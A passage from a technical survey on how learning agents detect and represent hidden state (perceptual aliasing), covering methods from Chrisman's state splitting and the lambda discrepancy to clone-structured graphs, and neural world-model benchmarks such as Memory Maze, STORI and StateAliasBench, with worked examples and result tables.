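A learner can show that more history improves its predictions. It should check this on results it did not use for fitting, since a model with a longer history can always fit the old results at least as well as one with a shorter history. If more history does not improve the predictions, there may still be hidden state. For example, the lock might have a second counter that jams it on every millionth tick.

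### Splitting a state by its past

Chrisman's 1992 paper narrowed the meaning of perceptual aliasing and proposed a remedy called the perceptual distinctions approach. The learner begins with few states and splits a state when what happened before the agent reached it helps predict what the agent will observe next.

Suppose the agent has pushed the door 400 times and opened it 100 times. None of the 100 pushes that came right after a success opened the door, but 100 of the 300 that came right after a failure did. If every push had an independent 1/4 chance of success, the probability that all 100 pushes after a success would fail is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The agent therefore replaces "closed door" with two states, one for each result of the last push.

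The learner can then test the new states in the same way. If it splits "last push failed" by the result before it, and then by the one before that, it ends up with four states, one for each tick, even though it never saw the clock.

In the 1990s Andrew McCallum proposed a stricter criterion, utile distinctions, which splits a state only if what happened before the agent reached it helps predict the return (total future reward). If two identical corridors lead to rooms with different wallpaper but the same reward, Chrisman's criterion separates the corridors, while McCallum's treats them as one state. McCallum's agents therefore need fewer states, but they miss distinctions that might be useful if the reward later changes.

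Either criterion can fail if the learner extends its memory only one step at a time. In Crutchfield and Feldman's sequence of two coin flips followed by a digit showing whether they match, the previous digit alone doesn't help to predict the next. A learner that tries a one-step memory, sees no improvement and stops never tries the longer memory it needs to find the pattern.

### Prediction errors that ought to be zero

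A learner can also look for aliasing in the errors of its value estimates. Jodogne and Piater (2011), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, used the temporal-difference error, which compares the estimated value of an action with what the agent finds one step later:

$$\Delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z_{t+1},a') - Q(z_t,a_t).$$

Here *z* is the agent state, *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor and *Q* is the estimated return from an action. In a deterministic environment, every error Δ is exactly zero once *Q* has converged, provided the agent state doesn't merge situations that differ in ways that matter. If it does, *Q* settles on an average over them. The errors then average zero, but individual errors remain, so Jodogne and Piater measure their variance and flag any agent state in which it exceeds a threshold.

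Whitehead and Ballard's row of positions from 0 to 6 gives a small example. The agent's senses merge positions 2 and 5. Suppose that the agent always starts at 0 and steps right, earns 1 on reaching position 6, and discounts by 0.9 per step. Half its steps from the merged position lead to position 3 and half lead to the goal. Writing *V* for the value of the merged position, the value of position 4 is 0.9*V* and that of position 3 is 0.81*V*, so

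$$V = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0.9)(0.81V), \qquad V \approx 0.787.$$

When the agent steps from the merged position to the goal, the error is 1 − 0.787 = +0.213. When it steps to position 3, the error is 0.9 × 0.637 − 0.787 = −0.213. The error's variance is therefore 0.045 at the merged position and zero everywhere else.

The test would give the same result if the merged position were a single real place where a coin flip sent the agent either to position 3 or to the goal. A high variance shows that something is unpredictable, without showing why. To find out, Jodogne and Piater look for a feature of the agent's input that accounts for the errors. For each candidate they divide the errors into those with the feature and those without it, and they choose the feature that minimises

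$$p_{+}\,\sigma^2_{+} + p_{-}\,\sigma^2_{-},$$

where the *p*'s are the shares of the two groups and the σ²'s are their variances. They accept the feature only if a t-test finds a significant difference between the groups. If a scratch on the floor were visible at position 5 and not at position 2, splitting by the scratch would reduce the variance to zero. With a coin flip, no feature would pass except by accident.

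The agents navigated by pictures of the floor. At first an agent put all the pictures in one class, so the aliasing came entirely from its own categories. The pictures contained enough information to remove it. In a simulated maze with transparent walls and slightly noisy moves, the agent selected 200 of 2,298 visual features and ended with 205 classes. It could then reach an exit from every part of the maze. When the floor was a photograph of a subway station, the agent used 144 of 3,739 features and 149 classes, and its behaviour was nearly optimal.

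Jodogne and Piater modelled their method on McCallum's U-Tree algorithm, which can also split by features of earlier observations. Both methods split greedily, so a split that later proves useless stays in place. Jodogne and Piater therefore added a step that merges classes with similar properties.

### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Another test can distinguish real randomness from aliasing without looking for a feature. It compares two estimates of a situation's value. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that followed the situation. One-step temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next situation, which assumes that it doesn't matter how the agent got there. If the agent state has the Markov property, both methods converge to the same value.

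Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turned this into a measure. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 blends the two methods:

$$V^{\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1} g^{(n)}\Big],$$

where *g*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the sum of the next *n* discounted rewards plus the discounted estimate of what follows them. At λ = 0 only the one-step estimate counts, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo average. The lambda discrepancy is the typical difference between the action values for two settings of λ:

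$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

In the row of positions, the real return is 1 from position 5 and 0.729 from position 2, so the Monte Carlo value of the merged position is 0.865.

| What the agent perceives | Monte Carlo value | One-step value | Difference | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 0.590 | 0.637 | −0.047 | 0 |
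| Position 1 | 0.656 | 0.708 | −0.052 | 0 |
| Positions 2 and 5, merged | 0.865 | 0.787 | +0.078 | 0.045 |
| Position 3 | 0.810 | 0.637 | +0.173 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 0.900 | 0.708 | +0.192 | 0 |

The root mean square of the differences over the agent's six steps gives a discrepancy of Λ = 0.118. If a coin flip at a single real place decided where the agent went, the one-step values and the variance would stay the same, but the Monte Carlo values would equal the one-step values, and Λ would be 0. The largest difference is at position 4, which is not aliased. The agent always reaches the goal two steps after position 4, but the one-step method values that position as if the next step led to an average of positions 2 and 5. It is therefore better to use the discrepancy to detect aliasing and the variance to locate it.

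Allen and colleagues illustrate the measure with a T-shaped maze. The first square is blue or red, a featureless corridor follows, and at the junction the agent goes up or down. If the first square was blue, going up earns 4 and going down loses 0.1. If it was red, the rewards are reversed. For an agent that always goes up, the Monte Carlo value of the blue square is 4 without discounting. The one-step method doesn't retain the colour in the corridor, so it averages the two rewards and gives (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95.

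"Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy" measures the discrepancy between the values that two methods, such as temporal-difference learning and Monte Carlo estimation, assign to the same observations. It proves that the discrepancy is zero for every policy when the observations are Markov. It also proves that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does, so an agent does not have to search for a policy that reveals the aliasing. But in some environments no policy produces a discrepancy. In Parity Check, for example, the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every estimate is zero under both methods.

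The locked door is another such case. If the agent sees only the closed door and is equally likely to start at any tick, both methods average over the same four ticks at every step, so they agree. A zero discrepancy can mean that the agent has not yet remembered enough for the two estimates to differ. Suppose instead that the agent remembers only the result of its last push. It always pushes, earns 1 when the door opens and discounts by 0.9. After a success, the Monte Carlo value is 2.12 and the one-step value is 2.31. After a failure, they are 2.63 and 2.56. If the lock used a die, all four values would be 2.5. Allen and colleagues also recommend adding memory in Parity Check, where almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory produced a discrepancy.

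An agent can also learn what to remember by reducing the discrepancy. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent network two value estimates with different λ and trained it to bring them together, alongside its usual training. They tested this on Battleship, the partly visible Pac-Man and two sizes of Rocksample, all adapted from Silver and Veness's tests of POMCP. Over 30 runs on each, agents with the extra objective learned faster and reached higher final scores. On the larger Rocksample, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that, while the new agents went on to collect rocks. The extra objective didn't help on several small classic problems, because the ordinary recurrent agent was already close to the best possible score.

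These agents compared estimates that were still changing during training, whereas the theorems concern estimates that have converged. The choice of λ matters too. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which relying on estimated future values distorts what an agent learns. The distortion hardly changed as λ rose to 0.95, then disappeared by about 0.99. The study concludes that no value of λ is safe in itself, because the effect depends on how far ahead the agent looks relative to how long the environment's hidden state lasts. Allen and colleagues tried no value above 0.95, at which an agent looks about 20 steps ahead. If a hidden variable takes hundreds of steps to have an effect, both of their estimates could be wrong in much the same way.

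### Describing a state by what would happen next

Once a learner knows that it has merged different situations, it needs a way to represent them separately. Predictive state representations do this without specifying any hidden variables. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) describes a state by the probabilities that future "tests" will succeed. A test consists of a sequence of actions and the observations that count as success, and its probability is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

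At the door, four tests are enough: push now and the door opens, wait one tick and then push, wait two ticks, or wait three. An agent that has no idea of the tick predicts (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). These are called core tests, because their probabilities determine the probability of every other test. In the linear version, the agent updates the vector of predictions *p* after action *a* and observation *o* by

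$$p' = \frac{M_{ao}\,p}{m_\infty^{\top} M_{ao}\,p},$$

where *M*<sub>ao</sub> is a learned matrix and *m*<sub>∞</sub> is a learned vector that rescales the result. Suppose that the agent pushes and the door stays shut. "Wait one tick and push" has now become "push now", so each probability moves up one place, and the last becomes 0 because the failure ruled out the first. Before rescaling, the vector is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0), and dividing by the sum of 3/4 gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

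These are the same numbers as in the belief state. But a belief state requires a list of hidden states, and the agent can estimate these numbers without one by counting what happened after each kind of history. Predictive state representations can also describe some systems that no POMDP with finitely many states can.

The learner can find the number of core tests it needs by making a table with one row for each test and one column for each group of histories. That number is the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. For the door, the rank is 4, and it stays 4 when the learner adds more tests and histories. If the learner includes only single-push tests, the rank is 2, and the learner will underestimate the hidden state. With real data, sampling noise keeps almost every row from being an exact weighted sum of the others,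 so the learner has to decide which differences are too small to count.

Boots and colleagues estimate such tables from recorded experience. They then compute the update matrices directly using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix. Given enough data, this converges to the right model, while older methods could get stuck at a poor one. They learned a model of a simulated robot with a camera and used it to plan a policy that was nearly optimal in the original simulation. Earlier learned models of this kind had been too inaccurate for such planning.

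### Several hidden copies of each observation

Clone-structured graphs keep hidden states but restrict them. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, give every observation a fixed number of hidden copies, or clones. A clone always produces its own observation, so the learner never has to work out what each hidden state looks like. It learns only which clone follows which after each action. If *C*(*x*) is the set of clones of observation *x*, the probability of a record is

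$$P(x_{1:N},a_{1:N-1})=\sum_{z_1\in C(x_1)}\cdots\sum_{z_N\in C(x_N)}P(z_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}P(z_{n+1},a_n\mid z_n).$$

The learner starts with random transition probabilities and improves them by expectation–maximization, which repeats two steps. First, it estimates how likely the agent was to be moving from clone *i* to clone *j* at each step of the record:

$$\xi_n(i,j)\propto \alpha_n(i)\,T(i,a_n,j)\,\beta_{n+1}(j).$$

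The factor α measures how well clone *i* fits everything up to step *n*, *T* is the current transition probability, and β measures how well clone *j* fits everything afterwards. Second, the algorithm adds up these estimates over the whole record and uses the totals as the new transition probabilities.

Suppose an agent has to tell apart two white rooms that look identical. It enters one from a red hall and leaves it for a garden, and it enters the other from a blue hall and leaves it for a cellar. It has walked both routes equally often. "White room" has two clones, W1 and W2. Under the random starting values, the red hall leads to W1 with probability 0.6, and the blue hall leads to W2 with probability 0.6. The garden and the cellar are equally likely to follow either clone.

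In the first round, the learner assigns 60 per cent of the visits from the red hall to W1. Those visits all ended in the garden, so the probability that W1 leads to the garden rises to 0.6, while for W2 it falls to 0.4. In the second round, a walk from the red hall to the garden has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for W1 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for W2, so the learner assigns 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent, of these walks to W1. Over the next three rounds the share grows to 84, 96 and 99.8 per cent, by which point each clone represents one room. The small imbalance at the start was necessary because clones with exactly equal probabilities would have stayed identical.

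If several identical rooms come in a row, the first clue to the learner's location may appear only at the far end. The factor β uses that clue to revise the learner's beliefs about the earlier steps. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) contrasts this with learners that update their belief only as new observations arrive and never revise their beliefs about earlier steps. The study used a clone graph to map 105 locations that showed only six tile colours.

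George and colleagues tested the method on random walks. In a room with 48 places and only four colours, it recovered the layout perfectly from 50,000 steps, using 48 distinct states. It also recovered a 6 × 8 room with a uniform interior, where only the places near the walls looked different. In a similar 9 × 11 room, it could not distinguish a few places in the middle. The method also learned to count laps. After training on a record of four identical laps around a track with a reward at the end, it had separate clones for each lap and predicted the reward correctly. This is the locked-door problem with laps instead of ticks.

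The hardest test used two 8 × 6 rooms that overlapped in a 3 × 3 corner patch. The first room also contained an exact copy of that patch elsewhere. The agent walked 10,000 steps in each room and never crossed from one to the other. The learned graph joined the rooms at the shared patch and kept the copy separate, in its correct place. When an agent started inside the shared patch, the clones for both patches were active, and stepping outside the patch resolved the ambiguity. The agent could then plan routes from one room to the other, even though it had never walked them.

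The record ruled out merging the copy with the original, because their surroundings differed within the same room, but it did not establish that the two rooms overlapped. Two separate rooms with identical corners would have produced the same walks, and the model had enough clones to represent them. The model learned the more compact map, which was correct because the experimenters had built the rooms to overlap. In a building with standard furniture, the same preference for compact maps could lead it to infer a passage between two floors that doesn't exist.

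### A map from inside a transformer

A network can predict well from its history without providing a usable map. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning in Partially Observed Environments* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) adds a discrete bottleneck to a transformer. The transformer reads all observations and actions so far, and the system replaces its output with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. A small network then has to predict the next observation from only that code and the next action. After training, the researchers count how often each action leads from one code to another and discard rare transitions. The remaining transitions form a graph in which an ordinary shortest-path program can plan.

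The rooms had 15 × 20 places, four colours and a 4 × 4 patch that appeared twice. In each test, the agent wandered for 300 steps between two places and then had to find a shorter way. The results are averages over ten rooms.

| Network | Next observation correct | Found a valid shorter route | Length relative to the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
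| Bottleneck, predicts 1 step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, predicts 1 step and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, predicts 3 steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The version that predicted one step failed because two places with identical neighbours give the same next observation for every action. Both places can therefore share one code, which creates shortcuts in the graph that do not exist in the room. This aliasing affected only the graph, which relies on the codes alone. The network's predictions stayed accurate because it computed each new code from the full history. High accuracy on the next observation is therefore no evidence that a model's internal states are safe to plan with. Predicting three steps ahead forces the codes to separate most of these places.

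The plain transformer and the LSTM had no graph and had to search by generating 100 random walks, so part of the gap in the table reflects the planning method. The experiment doesn't show that their internal states lacked the agent's position.

The bottleneck model kept its planning score when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the training observations with random ones, and when routes had to avoid a chosen colour if possible. It also worked in simulated 3D rooms, where the researchers first sorted the camera images into 128 categories, but only with four parallel bottlenecks; training did not converge with one. After training on more than 5,000 small rooms, the model could map a new one from a single walk. However, all of these rooms had the same layout in different colours, so the model only had to recognise a familiar layout.

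### Places that never look the same twice

Clone graphs and the bottleneck transformer both need observations that fall into clear categories, but in real images one place can look different on every visit. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) combined a clone graph with an image encoder and trained the two together by gradient descent. Each place in their grid worlds had a digit, and every visit showed a new handwritten example of it. The encoder had to identify the digit despite the changes in handwriting, and the clone graph had to tell apart places that shared a digit.

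The learned maps contained every real connection between neighbouring places. The table shows what share of the connections in each map were real, counted in two ways. The first count includes every transition with a probability above 0.01, and the second includes only those that the agent's most probable path used in more than 0.2 per cent of steps.

| World | Places | Image categories | Real connections, all transitions | Real connections, well-used transitions |
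|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with four digits | 16 | 4 | 44% | 100% |
| Corridors | 19 | 6 | 24% | 95% |
| Room with a uniform interior | 36 | 10 | 27% | 95% |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 16% | 100% |

Without the filter, most of the map's connections would be false. The filter works because the agent crossed each real connection hundreds of times, but a rarely used door could fall below the threshold and disappear from the map.

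The researchers also had to balance the encoder's training objective against the clone graph's. When they naively trained the two together, the clone graph's objective dominated and the encoder gave all images the same code. The training procedure includes an optional warm-up that uses the digits' labels. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have those labels, but Nikzad and colleagues say the encoder can learn its categories without the warm-up.

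They chose the number of clones by hand before training, and they say the most immediate open problem is adding clones as needed. Their worlds were also static, so the only hidden fact was where the agent stood. A clone graph needs a separate state for every combination of hidden facts. If the 87-place world also had ten doors that could each be open or locked, the graph would need 87 × 2¹⁰ = 89,088 states. Nikzad and colleagues suggest using a recurrent network for facts that change and the clone graph for the fixed layout.

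## How well do neural world models keep track of what they no longer see?

Most neural world models store the past as a vector of numbers or a list of recent inputs, which avoids the rapid growth of clone graphs. Both need far less memory, but neither guarantees that a particular fact will still be stored when a prediction depends on it.

### Where a network keeps the past

Two stacked frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving, but training cannot restore an observation that has dropped out of the window of stacked frames.

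A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how far back it can remember. At each step it combines its old memory vector with the new input to make the next vector, so a fact from a thousand steps ago can in principle survive. But the vector has a fixed size, and every update may overwrite older information. The survey *World Models* (2026) discusses NetHack, a dungeon game with thousands of item types and a map that the player sees only in part. It reports that recurrent world models can keep coherent beliefs there over thousands of steps, far beyond the point where frame stacking fails.

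Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, learns to act from futures that its own recurrent world model generates. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it splits the latent state into a deterministic part *d* and a stochastic part *z*:

$$d_t=f(d_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z\mid d_t,o_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(z\mid d_t).$$

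The function *f* computes *d* from the previous latent state and action without sampling, so *d* can carry a fact forward unchanged. The encoder *q* then samples *z* using the new observation, so *z* can add information that *d* lacks. The predictor *p* predicts *z* from *d* alone. When the model simulates a future, it has no observations, so it samples *z* from *p* and feeds the sample back into *f*.

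If *d* still contains the count of ticks at the door, *p* can give the next result with certainty. Without that count, *p* can at best give a probability of 1/4. The model can still generate a consistent sequence of pushes, because each sampled result is fed back into *d* and can change the next prediction. But a spread-out *p* looks the same whether the lock is random or the network has lost the count.

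One part of Dreamer's training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*, with any value below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) counted as 1, so reducing the divergence further doesn't lower the loss. If *p* always gave "opened" and "stayed shut" a probability of 1/2 each, the divergence would be 0.69 nats at every push. If nothing else on the screen were unpredictable, this part of the loss wouldn't lead the network to learn the clock. The other parts wouldn't help much, because they test the model using *q*, which already takes the observation into account. In a real video, other unpredictable changes may raise the total divergence above 1 nat.

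### Attention over history, and a repair for MuZero

A transformer keeps a separate entry for every recent step, so it doesn't have to compress the past into one vector. Attention, a learned weighting, lets it draw on the entries that matter for the current prediction. It can still fail to pick the right entry, and it can keep only a limited number of entries.

*UniZero* (2024) argues that planners like MuZero encode the current observation and start their search from there, so the root of the search tree contains no information about the past. But the original MuZero took in a window of past screens and actions, so the criticism applies best when that window is short or the relevant event is old.

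In the new design, an encoder turns each observation into its own latent state, and a transformer provides the memory by caching its intermediate results for recent steps. Every prediction in the search tree can use this cache. During training, MuZero's model gets an observation at the start of a sequence and then only actions, whereas this transformer reads every observation and predicts the next latent state, reward, policy and value at every step.

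*UniZero* compares five designs on the video game Pong, first with four stacked frames and then with one, which doesn't show where the ball is going. One design was MuZero with a popular extra loss that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real observation at that step. It learned quickly with four frames but failed to converge within 500,000 steps with one. The likely reason is that the encoding of a single frame contains no velocity, so the extra loss trains the model to discard any velocity it has inferred. A training loss can therefore cause aliasing even when the data contain enough information to avoid it.

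Another design started the search from a latent state that the model had carried forward over several steps, and its errors built up. A recurrent version of the new design also did poorly, but the experimenters reset its memory at fixed intervals, so this is weak evidence against recurrence in general. The transformer did best with either input.

The longer test was VisualMatch, in which an agent sees a colour, is distracted for a while and then has to pick the same colour. The transformer planner kept a high success rate as the delay grew. MuZero, which had no history at the root of its search tree, did badly at every delay. A transformer agent without tree search got worse as the delay increased.

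The cache still holds only a limited number of recent steps. In one set of tests it covered four, no more than a normal stack of frames. The model also learns to predict the next latent state by minimizing squared error, so it predicts an average of the possible next states wherever its memory doesn't determine the outcome, and better memory at the root of the search doesn't fix this.

### Remembering a maze

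In a maze, the hidden state stays fixed for a whole episode and the agent uncovers it piece by piece. Memory Maze tests whether an agent can remember what it has uncovered, using a new 3D maze each episode. The colour of the image border indicates a target object, and reaching it earns 1 point and sets another target. An agent that remembers the layout can walk straight to an object it passed long ago. Burchi and colleagues show DreamerV3 failing at this kind of memory. After the agent returns to its starting point, the model predicts views that don't match what it saw there earlier.

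They compared DreamerV3 with TWISTER, which uses a transformer, and R2I, which uses a state-space model. A state-space model is also recurrent, but its update is simple enough to compute in parallel over a long sequence during training. The scores are averages over at least three training runs.

| Player | 9 × 9 maze | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route every time | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
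| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| DreamerV3, 100 million steps | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER, 100 million steps | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I, 100 million steps | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, 400 million steps, learning during the episode | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

The programs beat the human in the smallest maze but fell behind in the largest. R2I doubled its score in the largest maze with four times the training, so a low score after 100 million steps doesn't prove that an architecture can't remember the map.

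The last row uses Burchi and colleagues' own method, which stores memory in the network's weights. At the start of an episode, the agent copies its trained networks. It saves what it sees in a separate store and, at each step, updates the copy on equal parts new and old experience. The image encoder stays frozen, while the part that predicts what comes next adapts to the current maze. The agent also retrains its policy inside the adapted model.

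The benefit of the updates grew as the agent saw more of the maze, and by 4,000 steps R2I was collecting 53.7 per cent more reward per step than without them. The experimenters tested the cause in a simpler 2D version of the task, where the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch around itself. In the largest maze, the updates raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185. Using the same computation to train on old experience alone raised it only to 47, so the gain came from the new observations. Updating on new observations alone raised it only to 118, because the networks overfitted to the first few steps.

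These are the best published scores on Memory Maze, but they are below the human score in the largest 3D maze. The method also needs about 40 minutes of computation per episode in that maze, and nobody has shown that it works when the maze changes out of the agent's sight.

### STORI: adding chance and hiding variables in Atari

Mazes test memory in isolation, while *STORI* alters Atari games in several ways, some of which add chance and others hide information from the agent. Its taxonomy starts from a deterministic version, in which the agent reads the game's labelled memory, and adds five types of unpredictability. *STORI* calls the last two types "agent-induced".

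| Type | What happens | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | Intrinsic chance |
| 2.1 | Random events occur whatever the agent does | Intrinsic chance |
| 2.2 | The rules change over time | Hidden state, if the change follows a schedule |
| 3.1 | The screen contains the information, but the agent has to learn to extract it | Limited capacity, or poor use of it |
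| 3.2 | The screen leaves out a relevant variable | Hidden state |

*STORI* counts the ordinary game screen as type 3.1, although a single screen also doesn't show motion. The researchers trained DreamerV3 and STORM, a transformer-based world-model agent, for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. They used three random seeds per condition and tested each trained agent over 100 episodes. The next table gives mean scores for DreamerV3 and then STORM.

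| Game | Default | Random action 30% of the time | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 60.7 / 24.2 | 8.7 / 9.2 | 13.8 / 16.4 |
| Boxing | 84.2 / 86.2 | 39.3 / 29.5 | 43.0 / 54.7 |
| Gopher | 3,235 / 3,812 | 1,137 / 1,304 | 11,334 / 951 |
| BankHeist | 562 / 1,016 | 198 / 128 | 664 / 468 |

In Breakout, a quarter of the hits on a block didn't count. In Gopher, 30 per cent of the attempts to fill a hole failed and earned nothing, and in BankHeist, the robber jumped to another city with probability 0.001 per step. Lower scores under these conditions are weak evidence about the world models, because even a player with a perfect model would lose points to random events it couldn't plan around, such as a paddle moving the wrong way.

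Boxing mixes chance with hidden state. A random event swapped the two boxers' colours six or seven times per round, and each swap lasted until the next. The timing of each swap was random, but afterwards the agent had to remember which boxer it controlled, or find out by moving.

*STORI* also tested the models' predictions under added chance by repeating one action for 1,000 steps of BankHeist, with and without the random jumps. The jumps raised the variance of the real game by 299 in the DreamerV3 test and 324 in the STORM test, but raised the variance of the models' predictions by only 0.005 and 0.012. The real rise was about 64,000 times the predicted one for DreamerV3 and 27,000 times for STORM. The paper concludes that both models underestimated the environment's variance by "300×", but that figure is the difference between the real and predicted rises, not their ratio.

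Even the ratio has to be interpreted carefully. A run of 1,000 steps contains one jump on average, and 37 per cent of such runs would contain none. A jump changes everything that follows, so it can add a great deal to the variance of a whole run, even though a correct forecast for the next step should give it a probability of only 0.001. The models clearly failed to reflect the added randomness, but how overconfident they were about any one step remains uncertain. The finding concerns intrinsic chance and doesn't show how well the models remember.

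The evidence on aliasing comes from the conditions that hid something. Here ± gives the spread over the three seeds.

| Game | Hidden from the agent | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball, outside one band of the screen | 10.7 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.9 |
| Breakout | Left half of the screen, 75% of the time | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 6.5 ± 2.5 |
| Breakout | All but a random circle | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 1.4 |
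| Boxing | The score and the clock | 86.9 ± 1.3 | 85.2 ± 11.8 |
| Boxing | Right half of the screen, 75% of the time | 61.7 ± 17.7 | 45.4 ± 26.6 |
| Boxing | The opponent, 70% of the time | 56.5 ± 18.5 | 52.7 ± 25.7 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnels | 1,521 ± 451 | 936 ± 107 |
| BankHeist | The city blocks, in 75% of frames | 850 ± 514 | 43 ± 23 |

A ball in Breakout moves in straight lines between bounces, so an agent that saw it cross the visible band could often work out where it would land. Neither DreamerV3 nor STORM did this well. In Boxing, agents coped with a half-hidden screen by keeping the opponent in the visible half. In BankHeist, DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates and robbed nearby banks as it moved between cities, so the missing blocks hardly mattered. STORM explored the cities, and its score collapsed. DreamerV3's high score therefore doesn't show that it remembered what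 was in the missing blocks.

The "concept drift" results also belong with aliasing, although *STORI* lists them as intrinsic. In all four games, the environment either switched to one of the conditions above after 300 steps or switched back and forth every 600. After the switch in BankHeist, the loss on the models' predictions of what comes next was five to seven times as high.

A separate, more direct test of memory compared how well each model predicted the next screen in six BankHeist cases when the blocks on the starting screen were visible and when they were hidden. On average, hiding the blocks made DreamerV3's predictions slightly worse (by 1.15 on a log scale, with a spread of 2.46) and STORM's better (by 3.32, with a spread of 2.86). *STORI* infers that DreamerV3's model is more brittle. But one case accounts for nearly all of DreamerV3's deficit, and the average deficit over the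 other five is 0.17.

Three seeds are too few to establish small differences between scores. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. DreamerV3's default score in Breakout was 60.7 ± 41.9, so the interval runs from below zero to about 165. In Gopher with random events it scored 11,334 ± 14,761, which could come from two runs near 2,800 and one near 28,400. *STORI* suggests that the agent may have found a loophole in the way the game cancelled rewards.

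Hiding the score and the clock in Boxing raised DreamerV3's mean from 84.2 to 86.9. *STORI* suggests that the model benefits from having less irrelevant detail to represent, but the gain may be luck. The interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to +6, STORM's mean fell by 1 point, and with 20 altered conditions and two agents, some scores would improve by chance. A safer conclusion is that hiding a variable does no visible harm when the best action rarely depends on it. STORM's fall in BankHeist, from 1,016 ± 148 to 43 ± 23, is one of the few results large enough to trust with three seeds.

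### Identical phone screens with different hidden states

StateAliasBench, which Liu and colleagues built to test world models of phone apps, removes chance. It contains 800 pairs of recorded histories from real Android applications. The two histories in a pair end on the same screen and are followed by the same action, but they leave the phone in different hidden states. In one pair, the user moves a file in the first history and cancels the move in the second. In both, the user then opens the same search box and types the file's name, but only one search finds the file.

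The pairs fall into four groups of 200: whether a file exists, what the clipboard contains, the order of a playlist or queue, and whether a timer will have gone off. Liu and colleagues checked that the complete input to each of three world models was identical within every pair. They also replayed 25 pairs on the device, three times for each history. All 150 runs gave the expected result, so any unpredictability is apparent randomness.

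A pair counts as solved only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. The table gives the percentage of pairs solved by Code2World-8B, which writes the next screen as web-page code.

| Given to the model besides the screen and action | All pairs | Files | Clipboard | Lists | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw history | 15.6 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 0 | 0 |
| State read from the best agent memory | 35.4 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 11.5 | 20.0 |
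| State from a trained estimator | 77.4 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 85.5 |
| True state | 86.5 | 85.5 | 100 | 61.5 | 99.0 |

The zeros in the top row are guaranteed because the two inputs in each pair are identical, so they are not evidence of the model's quality.

Given the raw history, the model does best with the clipboard, where it mainly has to find the last thing the user copied. It solves no pair that requires following a list through several changes or calculating the time left on a timer. Lists remain difficult even when the model is given the true state, which means much of the remaining error on them comes from drawing the next screen.

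The "best agent memory" is Mobile-Agent-v2, which keeps notes for an agent carrying out tasks on a phone. A general model with 8 billion parameters read those notes and wrote down the current state. The trained estimator has only 2 billion parameters. It learned from 2,538 recorded examples of the same four kinds, each labelled with the phone's true state, and recovered both states correctly in 85 per cent of pairs. Without this training, the same network did so in 15 per cent. Training also helped a different memory system, raising Code2World's result from 20 to 43 per cent.

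A description of each group told the estimator which variables to look for, an advantage that a learner in front of the locked door would lack. The estimator still did fairly well outside its training conditions, recovering the state in 80 per cent of histories from changed applications and 85 per cent of lengthened histories. Another language model wrote the question to ask in each of ten new cases, such as whether the user had granted microphone permission, and the estimator recovered both states in nine of them.

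### Remembering the event but not its effect

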